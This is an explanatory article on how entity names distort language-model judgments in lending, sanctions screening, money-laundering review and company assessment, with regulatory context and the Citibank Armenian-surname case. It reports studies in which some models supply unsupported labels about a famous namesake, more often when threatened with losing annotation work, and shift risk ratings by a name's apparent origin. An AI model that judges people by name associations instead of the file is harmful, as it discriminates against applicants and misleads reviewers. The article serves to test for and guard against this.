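# How Names of Companies, People and Places Distort Language Model Judgments in Finance and Compliance

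## How a name in a document can change a model's judgment

A name effect is the change in a language model's output when someone changes only an entity name (the name of a particular person, company, place or institution) in the document the model reads. Name effects matter to banks, lenders and compliance teams because the files they now give to models are full of names, and a rating that changes with the name may be based on something other than the file.

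In an invented example, a manufacturer's compliance team asks a model to rate a new supplier as low, medium or high risk. The file describes a maker of pipe fittings with six years of trading, audited accounts, two directors, one late tax filing and no match on any sanctions list. The model rates the supplier low risk when the name at the top is Bradley Fittings. When the name is changed to Karimov Fittings and every other word stays the same, the model rates it medium risk and recommends a closer look at who owns the company. Two copies of a document that differ only in the cue being tested are called a matched pair. A name-swap test, or counterfactual test, runs such pairs through a model and compares the outputs.

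### Language models and the files they read

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. Anything it learned about people named Karimov is stored in those numbers, where a reviewer can't look it up. The model uses both the file and these numbers to produce its answer, and the output doesn't show what came from each.

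In lending, a model may summarize bank statements or propose a risk grade. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025), a study from the British bank NatWest and University College London, lists credit risk assessment among the uses in which a person's name could reach the model. In investing, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes models that screen trading signals and mine company disclosures.

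Fraud and money-laundering teams review alerts, which are possible matches or suspicious events flagged by a screening system. A model can do the first check, called the level-1 review, and either clear the alert or pass it to an investigator. In sanctions screening, the system usually raises an alert because a customer's name resembles a name on a list. Due diligence is the check a firm makes before it takes on a customer, supplier or acquisition. For this work, a model reads ownership records and adverse media (news or other public reports linking a party to crime or misconduct) and writes up the risk.

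### Associative generalization

The most likely source of a name effect is associative generalization, in which the model judges a case by what its training text associated with a name, or with similar names, instead of by what the document contains. The association need not be a belief about the party in the file. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models prompts saying that Henry likes koalas, followed by an unfinished sentence about Michael's favorite food. The completions still leaned toward koalas, and in four of the nine models the effect was stronger when the sentences concerned two people than when they concerned one. In a related test, the person in the prompt only walked past a cosmetics store or came near something else stereotypically linked to women, and the share of answers guessing that the person was a woman rose from 14.2% to 34.8%.

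Chen and colleagues tested concepts rather than entity names, using very short prompts and mostly small models, so it is a guess that the same thing happens with loan files. This is worth testing because loan files also contain the names of employers, guarantors, streets and bank officers.

The model could have given Karimov Fittings a medium rating for any of three reasons. It may associate the name with Uzbekistan's first president, Karimov, whose family appears in much reporting on corruption. It may infer that the owners are Central Asian or Muslim and apply associations with that group from its training text. Or the string itself may affect the rating, because it is rarer in English business documents than Bradley. The rating would be the same in each case, but a test can distinguish the three explanations.

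### Recall of a known entity

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, isolated the effect of recall using the names of 995 widely viewed public figures. They put each famous name into a short text about an ordinary person, then ran the same text with up to four control names: one sharing the first name, one sharing the surname, one whose spelling differed by a single edit, and one unrelated name matched on region and gender. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) had to label the person's occupation, age bracket and country from the text alone, or say they could not determine it.

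When the text contradicted the famous person's details, for instance by making the namesake a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models answered with the famous person's details. When the text left those details out and mentioned only a choir or a vegetable garden, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for the unrelated name, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. The other two models always abstained on these fields. When Wang and Song changed the task wording to warn that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, Luna's gap on occupation grew to 25.7 points.

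Controls that shared only a first name or a surname produced no such labels, and near-miss spellings did so about 1% of the time. In a test, an effect caused by recall therefore appears with one exact name, nearly disappears when the spelling changes, and is absent for names the model does not recognize. In the supplier file, a tester would replace Karimov with another common Uzbek surname that no famous person has and check whether the rating drops back to low. Wang and Song's evidence suggests that a surname alone rarely triggers recall, so the presidential family is a less likely explanation for the rating than it first appears.

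Names can also change a model's scores, which is more serious than changing its fact labels. Wang and Song had the models score job applicants for leadership on a scale of 1 to 10, using profiles that listed only hobbies. A famous name raised the score by 0.28 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna, though the Luna result was not significant after correction for multiple testing in the held-out sample. Gemini's scores rose even though it had supplied no remembered occupation, age or country in the labeling task. A tester who checked only whether the model adds facts about a party would have missed this effect.

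Company names also trigger recall. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) set one real skincare brand among nine invented ones with the same price, rating, review count and ingredient description. Equal treatment would have given each brand about a tenth of the recommendations, but the models picked the real one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) added one line naming a backer to a prompt about a business model. Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk raised the rating by 12 to 13 points compared with the unknown name Saeid Kazemi. That comparison mixes the effect of recall with the effect of a name's apparent origin, because Saeid Kazemi is also recognizably Iranian.

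Older models reacted to much weaker cues, such as a first name alone. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that the 2019 model GPT2-XL gave "Trump" a 70.8% probability of following the word "Donald" alone, and 34.1% when the sentence introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. In question-answering models of the time, swapping two names in a passage changed the answer in 0.2% to 15.7% of cases, depending on the model. Wang and Song's test found no effect from shared first names, so these older results are weak evidence about current systems.

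The effect of a name the model recognizes can depend on the rest of the file. A small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, used the name of Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, who spread typhoid without having symptoms. The model read fictional outbreak reports that varied the suspect's job, symptoms, lab result and pathogen, and answered whether the information justified public health action. Mallon's name raised the odds of a yes compared with 33 ordinary names and three near-miss spellings such as Mallan. The increase was largest when the lab result was positive and smallest when it was negative, where it was sometimes indistinguishable from noise. In the typhoid reports, the increase was also larger when the suspect was a cook without symptoms, which is weaker medical evidence but a closer match to Mallon's story.

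This evidence comes from one name, one small model answering without reasoning steps, and a medical task, so it is weak evidence about finance. If the pattern carries over, a notorious name would mostly distort judgments of files that already look somewhat suspicious, and a tester who ran only clean files would miss the effect.

### Inference of a group

Models are good at guessing a person's group from a name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models names and counties from voter files in Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race, and asked them to classify each voter by race. The study compared the models with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard American method, which combines census tables of surnames by race with the racial makeup of the person's area.

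The paper's headline comparison is up to 84.7% accuracy against 68.2% for BISG, but the two numbers come from different samples. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.7% on 300 Florida records, where BISG scored 79.8%. On the main Florida sample of 10,000 voters, the figures were 83.8% and 68.2%. This gap is partly due to the sample design, which included equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. BISG does poorly on minorities, and identified 48.8% of Black voters in Florida, against 81.7% for Gemini. Among 1,000 local officials, about 65% of them White, the gap was smaller, at 90.4% against 84.5%.

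Much of the models' advantage over BISG comes from first names, which this form of BISG ignores. In Florida, Gemini reached 82.8% from the full name without location, and 69.7% from the surname alone. The models probably didn't just memorize the voter files. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), which runs the same kind of test, finds that accuracy holds for voters who registered after the models' training ended and for synthetic names that appear in no voter file. World knowledge seems to help more generally. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites earlier work that credits such knowledge for language models' lead over older neural networks in predicting nationality.

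The ability to infer a person's group from a name is uneven outside the United States. On Lebanese voter records, Dasanaike found 64.3% accuracy across seven religious sects, from 97.4% for Armenian Orthodox voters to 12.2% for Roman Catholics. For Indian caste categories, accuracy was 74.0% in land records from Bihar, where surnames often mark caste, and 57.0% for village heads in Rajasthan, where they mostly do not. A tester who uses names to signal group membership cannot assume that the model will identify every group equally well.

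These results don't show that a model uses the ethnic group a name suggests when it rates a loan. Dasanaike asked for ethnicity directly, but a credit prompt contains no such question. A model may be able to sort names by origin but not do so when it reads an income statement. It may also infer the group and encode it in its internal representation, the numbers it computes between input and output, without any visible change in its decision. This possibility matters for race in mortgage lending. To show that a model uses the group, a tester has to look at its decisions. The tester runs the same document under many names from each group, none of them famous, and checks whether ratings shift together by group.

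Pelosio and colleagues come closer to testing how models use names. They took a standard set of questions about national stereotypes and replaced labels such as "the Indian family" with typical first names, as in "Santhosh's family". When the text gave the answer, the six models were right at least 94% of the time and showed almost no lean toward the stereotype. When it didn't, and the correct answer was "Unknown", every model still showed some lean, though names produced a much weaker one than labels. On a scale where 0 means no lean and 1 means a stereotyped answer every time, Claude Haiku scored 0.290 with labels and 0.091 with names, and GPT-4o scored 0.035 and 0.006. Claude Haiku guessed instead of answering "Unknown" about as often with names (59% of the time) as with labels (62%), but its wrong guesses followed the stereotype less. The models are now old, and the questions are about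 matters such as smelly houses and organized crime rather than credit files.

### Surface features

A name's script, language, spelling and frequency in the training data can also affect a model's judgment. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, describe a strong preference for Western-associated entities when models work in non-Western languages, so the language of a document may matter as well as the names in it.

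A name's spelling affects how a model splits it into tokens, which a human reader would not notice. Many models take in "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against the vocabularies of 12 models. Among frequent names, 47.2% of those associated with White Americans were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black Americans, and a gap remained after adjustment for frequency and length. They then paired single-token names with split names from the same racial and gender group and measured how strongly three small models, midway through their computation, favored adjectives suggesting trustworthiness in a lending prompt. On average, the models favored these adjectives slightly more for single-token names, but one of the three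 showed the opposite pattern. The study measured internal states, not loan decisions, and Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that the splitting causes the difference, since split names may also differ in how training text used them.

A tester can look for this effect by comparing names from the same group. If Karimov and a rarer Uzbek surname get different ratings and neither has a famous bearer, group inference is a poor explanation for the difference. Comparing the ratings for one name written in Cyrillic and in Latin letters is a more precise test, because the party stays the same.

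### Chance, error and legitimate knowledge

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give the same file under the same name two different ratings. If two copies of a file differ only in the name and get different ratings, that single comparison is therefore weak evidence that the name mattered. The tester has to run each version several times and check whether ratings differ more between names than between runs with the same name.

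In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) had Claude rank the 20 most attractive value stocks among about 500 large American companies, once with stock tickers and once with anonymous codes. Over five repetitions, about seven of the 20 picks changed on average. The tickers may not have caused all seven changes, because two lists made with tickers might also differ from each other. The direction of the changes is better evidence that names affect the ranking, since the health insurers Elevance and Cigna ranked higher with tickers than with codes in four of the five runs.

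A name does not always shift a model's judgment in the same direction. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, changed only a document's filename and found that three leading models scored the document differently. The size and direction of the shifts depended on both the document and the label, and there was no consistent penalty for an Asian name. Such shifts can cancel out in an average and still change the outcome for a particular applicant.

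A fact check will not catch a name effect. Of the 359 labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to famous names without support in the text, 354 were true of the famous person. They were still wrong answers to the task, and the same labels would be applied to anyone who shares the name. Factual errors about the entity are a separate failure, and they occur too. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to recognize a specific person behind 19.9% of Wang and Song's unrelated control names. In compliance work, a true fact about the wrong Karimov may be harder to correct than an invented one, because real press clippings support it.

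Some of what is known about a named company or person should inform the decision. A sanctions reviewer cannot do the job without the name, and a due diligence analyst who recognizes a company from a fraud case should follow that up. Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to hide names from the model wherever one would hide them from a human analyst doing the same work, and to leave them visible where the task requires background knowledge. The law further limits what a lender may infer from a name. Even where background knowledge is allowed, the reviewer needs a source outside the model, such as a court record or a dated article that identifies this particular company, because an output like "Look more closely at the owners" doesn't show which Karimov it was based on, or whether it was based on a particular Karimov at all.

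## When a name may count, and what regulators expect

Before running a name-swap test, a tester has to decide whether and how the name is allowed to affect the answer. The same test result can be a pass in one task and a failure in another. A sanctions reviewer's decisions should sometimes change with the customer's name, but a loan officer whose decisions changed with it would probably be breaking the law.

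A useful test is whether a second person could check how a name affected a judgment. A reviewer can use a name to find a record about this particular party, such as a credit report, a company registration, an entry on a sanctions list or a court judgment. If the record changes the answer, someone else can open it and disagree. But a name can also merely suggest something, such as where a family came from or which scandal a similar-sounding company was part of. Nobody can check such an association, and it attaches to everyone with a similar name.

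The table gives example swaps for four kinds of work, with the result a tester should expect from a sound model.

| Task | What the tester changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The applicant's name, throughout the file, from Anna Weber to Gayane Petrosyan | No change |
| Sanctions screening | The customer's surname, from the listed person's surname to an unrelated one | The model may clear the alert |
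| Sanctions screening | Both the customer's name and the listed name, to a new pair that match equally well | No change |
| Money-laundering review | The destination of a payment, from France to a country on an official high-risk list | The risk rating may rise |
| Money-laundering review | The payee's name, from a French one to a Persian one, with the destination fixed | No change |
| Company assessment | An unknown company's name, to that of a company with a documented fraud | The rating may fall, if the model cites the fraud |
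| Company assessment | One unknown company's name, to another | No change |

### Credit

A lender needs the applicant's name to confirm identity and pull the right credit report. Once the lender has the report, the name provides no further legitimate evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

The name can still matter if it doesn't match other names in the file. If the application is in one name and the bank statements are in another, the lender has good reason to ask why. A tester who changes the name in only one place creates this mismatch, and a model would be right to react to it.

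US law does not accept predictive accuracy as a reason to treat applicants differently by national origin or race. Surnames correlate with region and ethnic group, which in some loan portfolios may correlate with default, so a model that ignores surnames could lose a little accuracy. But a lender that uses surnames this way is using a proxy, a neutral-looking fact that stands in for a protected characteristic. Staff at Citibank reasoned about surnames in much this way, and the case against the bank is described below.

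### Sanctions screening

In sanctions screening, a customer's name is evidence only of whether the customer is the person on the list. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, wrote a short bank policy for deciding this and gave it to several models. Under the policy, a reviewer may clear an alert if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, or if the customer's name differs by more than spelling, word order or a missing middle name. A difference in nationality is not enough to clear the alert. The reviewer sends any alert they cannot clear to an investigator.

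A model that follows this policy should give different answers for different names. When a customer shares a listed person's date of birth but has a different family name, the model can clear the customer only by judging that the names don't match. But a name is not evidence of guilt, so the model should clear an Arabic-named customer whose birth date rules out a match as readily as it clears an Irish-named one.

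Equal treatment in this sense still leaves some people facing more checks than others. As Huyut notes, common given names and transliterated surnames produce alerts that are almost all false positives. Someone whose name resembles many watchlist entries will trigger more alerts, even if the reviewer handles every alert the same way. Mistaken matches have led to lawsuits, but this extra burden comes from the list and the matching software. To judge the language model, a tester therefore compares how it handles alerts of equal strength.

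### Money-laundering review

A reviewer checking for money laundering may treat some countries as riskier than others. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. EU law requires closer checks on business involving countries that the EU designates as high-risk. Such a country is relevant to the review when the file records it as a fact, for instance as the customer's country of residence or the destination of a payment.

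A foreign-sounding name does not show that a customer has ties to a high-risk country. A customer named Hosseini may come from a family that has lived in London for three generations, and a shell company in a high-risk country may be called Bradley Holdings. A model that raises Hosseini's risk rating because of the name substitutes a guess for country information that the reviewer could look up.

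A customer's name and a payment's destination often suggest the same country in real files. If a customer named Hosseini sends money to Iran, a high risk rating may be due to the destination, the name or both. A tester can separate them by changing only the name, then only the destination. Where real case data don't allow such swaps, statisticians have methods for splitting an effect into legitimate and unfair paths.

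Company names that contain a place are harder to judge. The name "Tashkent Pipe Trading" is some evidence that the company does business in Uzbekistan. But companies are often named after places where they no longer operate, or never did, so the reviewer should treat the name as a reason to look up the registration.

### Company assessment

An analyst assessing a company may use more outside knowledge than a loan officer assessing a person. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 over €1.9 billion that probably never existed. An analyst who knows this should mention it when reviewing a file on the company. A model should be free to do the same, on two conditions.

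A fact about a named company, person or place should count only if it bears on the question and the model can give a source that a reviewer can open. Wirecard's fraud matters a great deal to a supplier deciding whether to trust the accounts of Wirecard's successor, but it is irrelevant to whether a table in an old annual report adds up. A general impression that a company is solid or shady does not meet the source requirement, even when it is correct.

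The firm wants some assessments to use no outside knowledge, as when several analysts score the same set of accounts so that the firm can compare companies on equal terms. Cuccarese's rule of thumb applies in these cases, and the firm should hide the name. Small companies need extra care because many carry the owner's surname. If a bank lets a model draw on its associations with "Karimov Fittings", the model may be judging the Karimov family.

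### US credit law

Regulators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore do not appear to require name-swap testing. Their rules mostly set out what a firm may not do or must achieve, and the firm chooses how to check that it complies.

The main US law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids creditors to discriminate in any part of a credit transaction on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive income from public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which covers business credit as well as consumer credit and mortgages, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Regulation B therefore applies to a bank that uses a model to grade loans to small companies.

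Names are not a prohibited ground, but a name becomes a legal problem when a lender uses it as a proxy for one.

Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. A name-swap test measures something close to disparate treatment, since only the name changes. It can't detect the disparate impact of a rule such as a minimum loan size, because the minimum is the same under every name.

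For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognized both. Under its "effects test", a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removed the test, and the regulation now provides that ECOA does not recognize it.

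The revised regulation took effect on July 21, 2026 and remains in force in December. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in May to overturn it but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the written arguments run until January 12, 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal, possibly as far as the Supreme Court. On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

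The lawsuits are largely about how to read the statute. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no language about the effects of a lender's actions, whereas the Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. Opponents point to the Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA, which said courts were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. They also note that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how far a violation was intentional, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. The CFPB answers that this wording may refer to degrees of intent. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under ECOA, and two more have assumed it without deciding, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

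Some US lending laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them, and some state laws do as well. A mortgage lender therefore still has to look at the effects of neutral criteria, and a credit card issuer may have to under state law.

### Intent and language models

The revised Regulation B still bars proxies, but the CFPB says this applies only when a lender designs or uses a neutral criterion in order to favor or harm people because of a protected characteristic. It is unclear how this applies to a language model. If a lender's model gives Gayane Petrosyan a lower grade than Anna Weber on the same file, the lender could argue that it had no such intent because nobody there chose surnames as a criterion. Petrosyan could reply that the lender treated two identical applicants differently because one seemed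 to be Armenian, and that this is plainly disparate treatment.

Petrosyan's case would be stronger if the lender had run a name-swap test, seen the gap and kept using the model. This gives lenders an incentive not to test. Regulation B partly offsets that incentive with a privilege for self-tests, which prevents agencies and applicants from obtaining the results for use in a case alleging a violation. The privilege has conditions, including that the lender correct any likely violation it finds. Before running a name-swap test on a model, a lender should ask its lawyers whether the test would qualify.

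The revised regulation also covers credit scoring systems that a lender has derived from data and shown to be statistically sound. Such a system may use age as a variable, within limits, but no other prohibited characteristic. A general-purpose language model that reads a file and proposes a grade will rarely meet this standard, because the lender has to validate the system on its own data. The regulation treats all other systems as judgmental, the same category as a human underwriter's discretion. The CFPB warns that disparate treatment could occur where a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion, and a language model that comments on a conventional credit score adds something very like discretion.

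Critics told the CFPB that disparate impact matters most for AI credit models, because intent is so hard to prove with them. The bureau replied that disparate-treatment claims would still cover neutral policies used as proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that expand access to credit. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change.

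Some lenders who supported the change asked whether they could keep estimating their applicants' ethnicity, with a method such as BISG, to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined to clarify this, saying the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also declined to state that statistical gaps alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and left that question to the courts. A name-swap test avoids part of this difficulty because the tester assigns the names and doesn't have to guess any real applicant's ethnicity.

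### The duty to give reasons

ECOA also requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific reasons. The April 2026 rule left that part of Regulation B unchanged.

A name effect can make these reasons false without anyone lying. If the model rejects Petrosyan and lists a high debt-to-income ratio as the reason, but approves Weber with the same ratio, the ratio cannot fully explain the rejection. A tester can find such cases by saving the stated reasons along with the decisions. The tester should also compare the reasons when both applicants were rejected, since they can differ even then.

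### The Citibank surname case

The clearest US example of a name effect in lending involved human employees, not a language model. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) describes how, from 2015 to 2021, Citibank employees who manually reviewed applications for store-branded credit cards gave extra scrutiny to applicants whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", especially if the address was in or near Glendale, California, which has a large Armenian community. They often rejected these applicants, and in other cases offered worse terms, demanded proof of income, blocked the account or sent the applicant to the fraud unit.

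The employees suspected these applicants of planning to "bust out", meaning to run up large charges and leave the country without paying. Some called them "Armenian bad guys". According to the CFPB, supervisors penalized staff who failed to spot and reject such applications, and told them not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. In 2016 one employee described a case as "possible credit abuse/YAN" and asked a colleague for reasons to use in rejecting the applicant, and the colleague sent several. In 2018 another employee wrote that the bank could not tell customers it was turning them down because they lived in Glendale.

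The CFPB concluded that Citibank had discriminated by national origin and had given applicants false reasons. The bank consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to pay $1.4 million to the people affected and a $24.5 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Citibank, N.A* case summary. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*, Chopra acknowledged that companies must limit fraud but said this "should never be an excuse" to violate fair lending laws.

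The order required Citibank to analyze its manual credit decisions statistically at least once a year and to check specifically for the Armenian surname pattern. If the analysis found possible discrimination, the bank had 60 days to look for the cause and correct it. This is about as close as a US regulator has come to ordering a test for name effects, but the order applied only to Citibank and involved comparing real applicants who were similar on paper, not swapping names on one file.

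On October 16, 2025 the CFPB, by then under acting director Russell Vought, ended its consent order against Citibank about three years early and waived any noncompliance with it. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) records that the bank had paid the penalty and the redress and had taken steps to prevent future violations. It repeats the 2023 findings and does not retract them.

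In April 2026, Senator Adam Schiff of California asked the bureau for an explanation in his office's *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination* (2026). Banking Dive reported on Vought's reply in May. Vought called the events "rogue conduct by a few underwriters at one location" and wrote that Citi had dismissed the employees as soon as it learned of the conduct in 2020. He also wrote that so few applications were involved that the impact "was not even detectable in any statistical analysis".

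The last claim conflicts with the 2023 order, which reports regressions showing that Citibank rejected applicants with these surnames more often than similar applicants, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. One possible explanation is that the regressions covered only applications sent for manual review, and an effect at one site could vanish in an analysis of the whole card business. Vought's letter, as reported, doesn't resolve the conflict. Either way, someone testing a model should measure the effect on the cases the model actually decides, because including the thousands of applications that never reach the model would dilute it.

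Vought also objected that more than 100 of the 573 people who received redress were not Armenian, and gave the surnames "Christian" and "Bryan" as examples. Vought treats this as proof that the CFPB paid people whom the practice had not affected. That may be true of some of them, but a reviewer who judges surnames by their last letters will also deny cards to people named Bryan. Nobody has shown how many of the more than 100 were denied cards this way.

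A name-swap test can use both details. Comparing names like Bryan and Christian with Petrosyan shows whether a model reacts to the spelling or to the origin it infers. Testing each surname with a Glendale address and with an address elsewhere shows whether surname and address together have an effect that neither has alone. In the Citibank case, the CFPB found that the combination made rejection more likely.

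### Model risk guidance and the mortgage buyers

US bank supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, which was the standard text for years. It advised banks to have people independent of a model's developers test it, and to keep monitoring it in use. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that does not cover generative AI. A bank would still be wise to test and monitor language models in the same way, but it should not expect to find instructions for testing name effects in the guidance.

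Mortgage lenders face firmer demands from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. Freddie Mac issued an AI governance framework in December 2025, and Fannie Mae followed in April 2026. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, say both frameworks are mandatory and require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, but add that practical methods for auditing such systems for bias remain limited. The frameworks are conditions of doing business with the two companies, not laws, so a lender that sells no loans to either company can ignore them. A lender that does sell to them could sensibly include records of a name-swap test in its documentation, though the frameworks are not known to require this.

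### European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. Providers of these credit systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They could include a name-swap test in that assessment, but the Act doesn't require one.

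These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. On that timetable, they do not bind lenders yet, though other EU law does. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to ban direct and indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin in services offered to the public. The EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

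The high-risk class covers credit decisions about individuals, so a model that grades loans to companies falls outside it. The Act also exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank could run one model that scores applicants and another that flags suspected fraud, and the high-risk duties would apply only to the first, even though both receive the same surnames. The Citibank employees were making credit decisions, but they looked at surnames because they suspected fraud. A bank that tests only its credit model, because only that model is legally high-risk, could miss greater harm from names in its fraud model.

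A separate regulation, which applies from July 2027, covers customer checks against money laundering. According to Huyut's summary, its Article 76(5) allows banks to use AI in due diligence decisions, but decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to check one more or less closely, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision.

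The decisions on this list are about the customer relationship. They do not obviously include clearing a single alert, but an alert that the model escalates may well lead to closer checks or a closed account. Banks will have to work out where in that sequence a person must intervene.

Human intervention does not by itself remove a name effect. A reviewer who sees one file under one name cannot tell that the model's summary would have been milder under another. The reviewer would have to read the underlying records and reach an independent view, which takes much of the time the model was supposed to save. A name-swap test can help a bank decide where that effort is worthwhile, for instance by showing that summaries are stable for most customers but harsher for those with names from a particular region.

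### United Kingdom and Singapore

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids service providers from discriminating by race, which the Act defines to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. It also covers indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, so a British lender must justify a neutral criterion that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage. An American lender does not have to do so under ECOA as the CFPB now reads it. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

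Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, addressed the matter more directly in voluntary principles published in 2018. Under these principles, firms should justify using personal attributes as inputs to automated decisions and make sure that such decisions do not systematically disadvantage any group without justification. In November 2025 the authority proposed fuller guidelines on AI risk for financial firms, which also cover generative AI. The 2018 wording does not fit names well, because a firm that gives a language model a whole loan file includes the name without choosing it as an input. The firm may only find out that the model used the name by changing it and comparing the results.

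## Choosing the names and building matched documents

The name-swap test is based on the correspondence audit, a field experiment in which researchers send decision-makers matched applications or letters that differ in the sender's name. Social scientists designed these audits to study discrimination by people, but most of what they learned about choosing names applies to models too.

### Audits of employers and loan officers

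In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a typically White name to one résumé and a typically Black name to the other. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience.

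A minority of employers produced the whole gap. No applicant got a call for 83% of the advertisements, so those employers could not show a preference. Employers favored the White names for 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black names for 3.5%.

Hanson, Hawley and colleagues brought the method to credit in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (2016). In 2012 they sent each of 5,181 American mortgage loan officers two emails, a week apart, asking for help with a home loan. They varied the sender's name and credit score. Officers answered 68.3% of the emails with White names and 65.7% of those with Black names. Hanson and colleagues estimate that a Black name reduced the chance of a reply about as much as lowering the credit score by 71 points.

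Among officers emailed by one sender with a White name and one with a Black name, 17.9% replied only to the White name and 16.1% only to the Black name. Most of these one-sided replies probably had nothing to do with the names, since people overlook emails for many reasons. The name effect is the difference between the two figures, 1.8 percentage points, which fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

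### Audits of company-formation agents and banks

Two audits by Findley, Nielson and Sharman come closer to compliance work. In the earlier one, *Global Shell Games*, they posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and asked which identity documents the firm required. The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others came from countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. The consultants meant to suggest terrorist financing were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

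In the international sample, 44.9% of the firms ignored the low-risk consultants, 53.6% ignored the corruption-risk consultants and 58.1% ignored the terrorism-risk ones. International rules call for closer checks on riskier customers, but firms asked for certified identity documents from only about 15% of the consultants in each high-risk group, compared with 19% of the low-risk ones. The name, country and line of work all changed together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the difference was due to the name. Similarly, a tester who changes "Lennart Andersson, Sweden" to "Abdullo Ogorodov, Uzbekistan" in a due diligence file cannot tell how much of any change in the model's judgment is due to the name and how much to the country.

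The later audit separated the company's name from its country of registration, which signalled risk. In *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe legally registering 12 companies and using them to request accounts at about 5,000 banks, approaching each bank three times. They made the company names from random four-letter acronyms and checked that none was already well known. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an article by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the countries included Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, Pakistan for terrorist financing, and Australia and New Zealand as the low-risk comparison.

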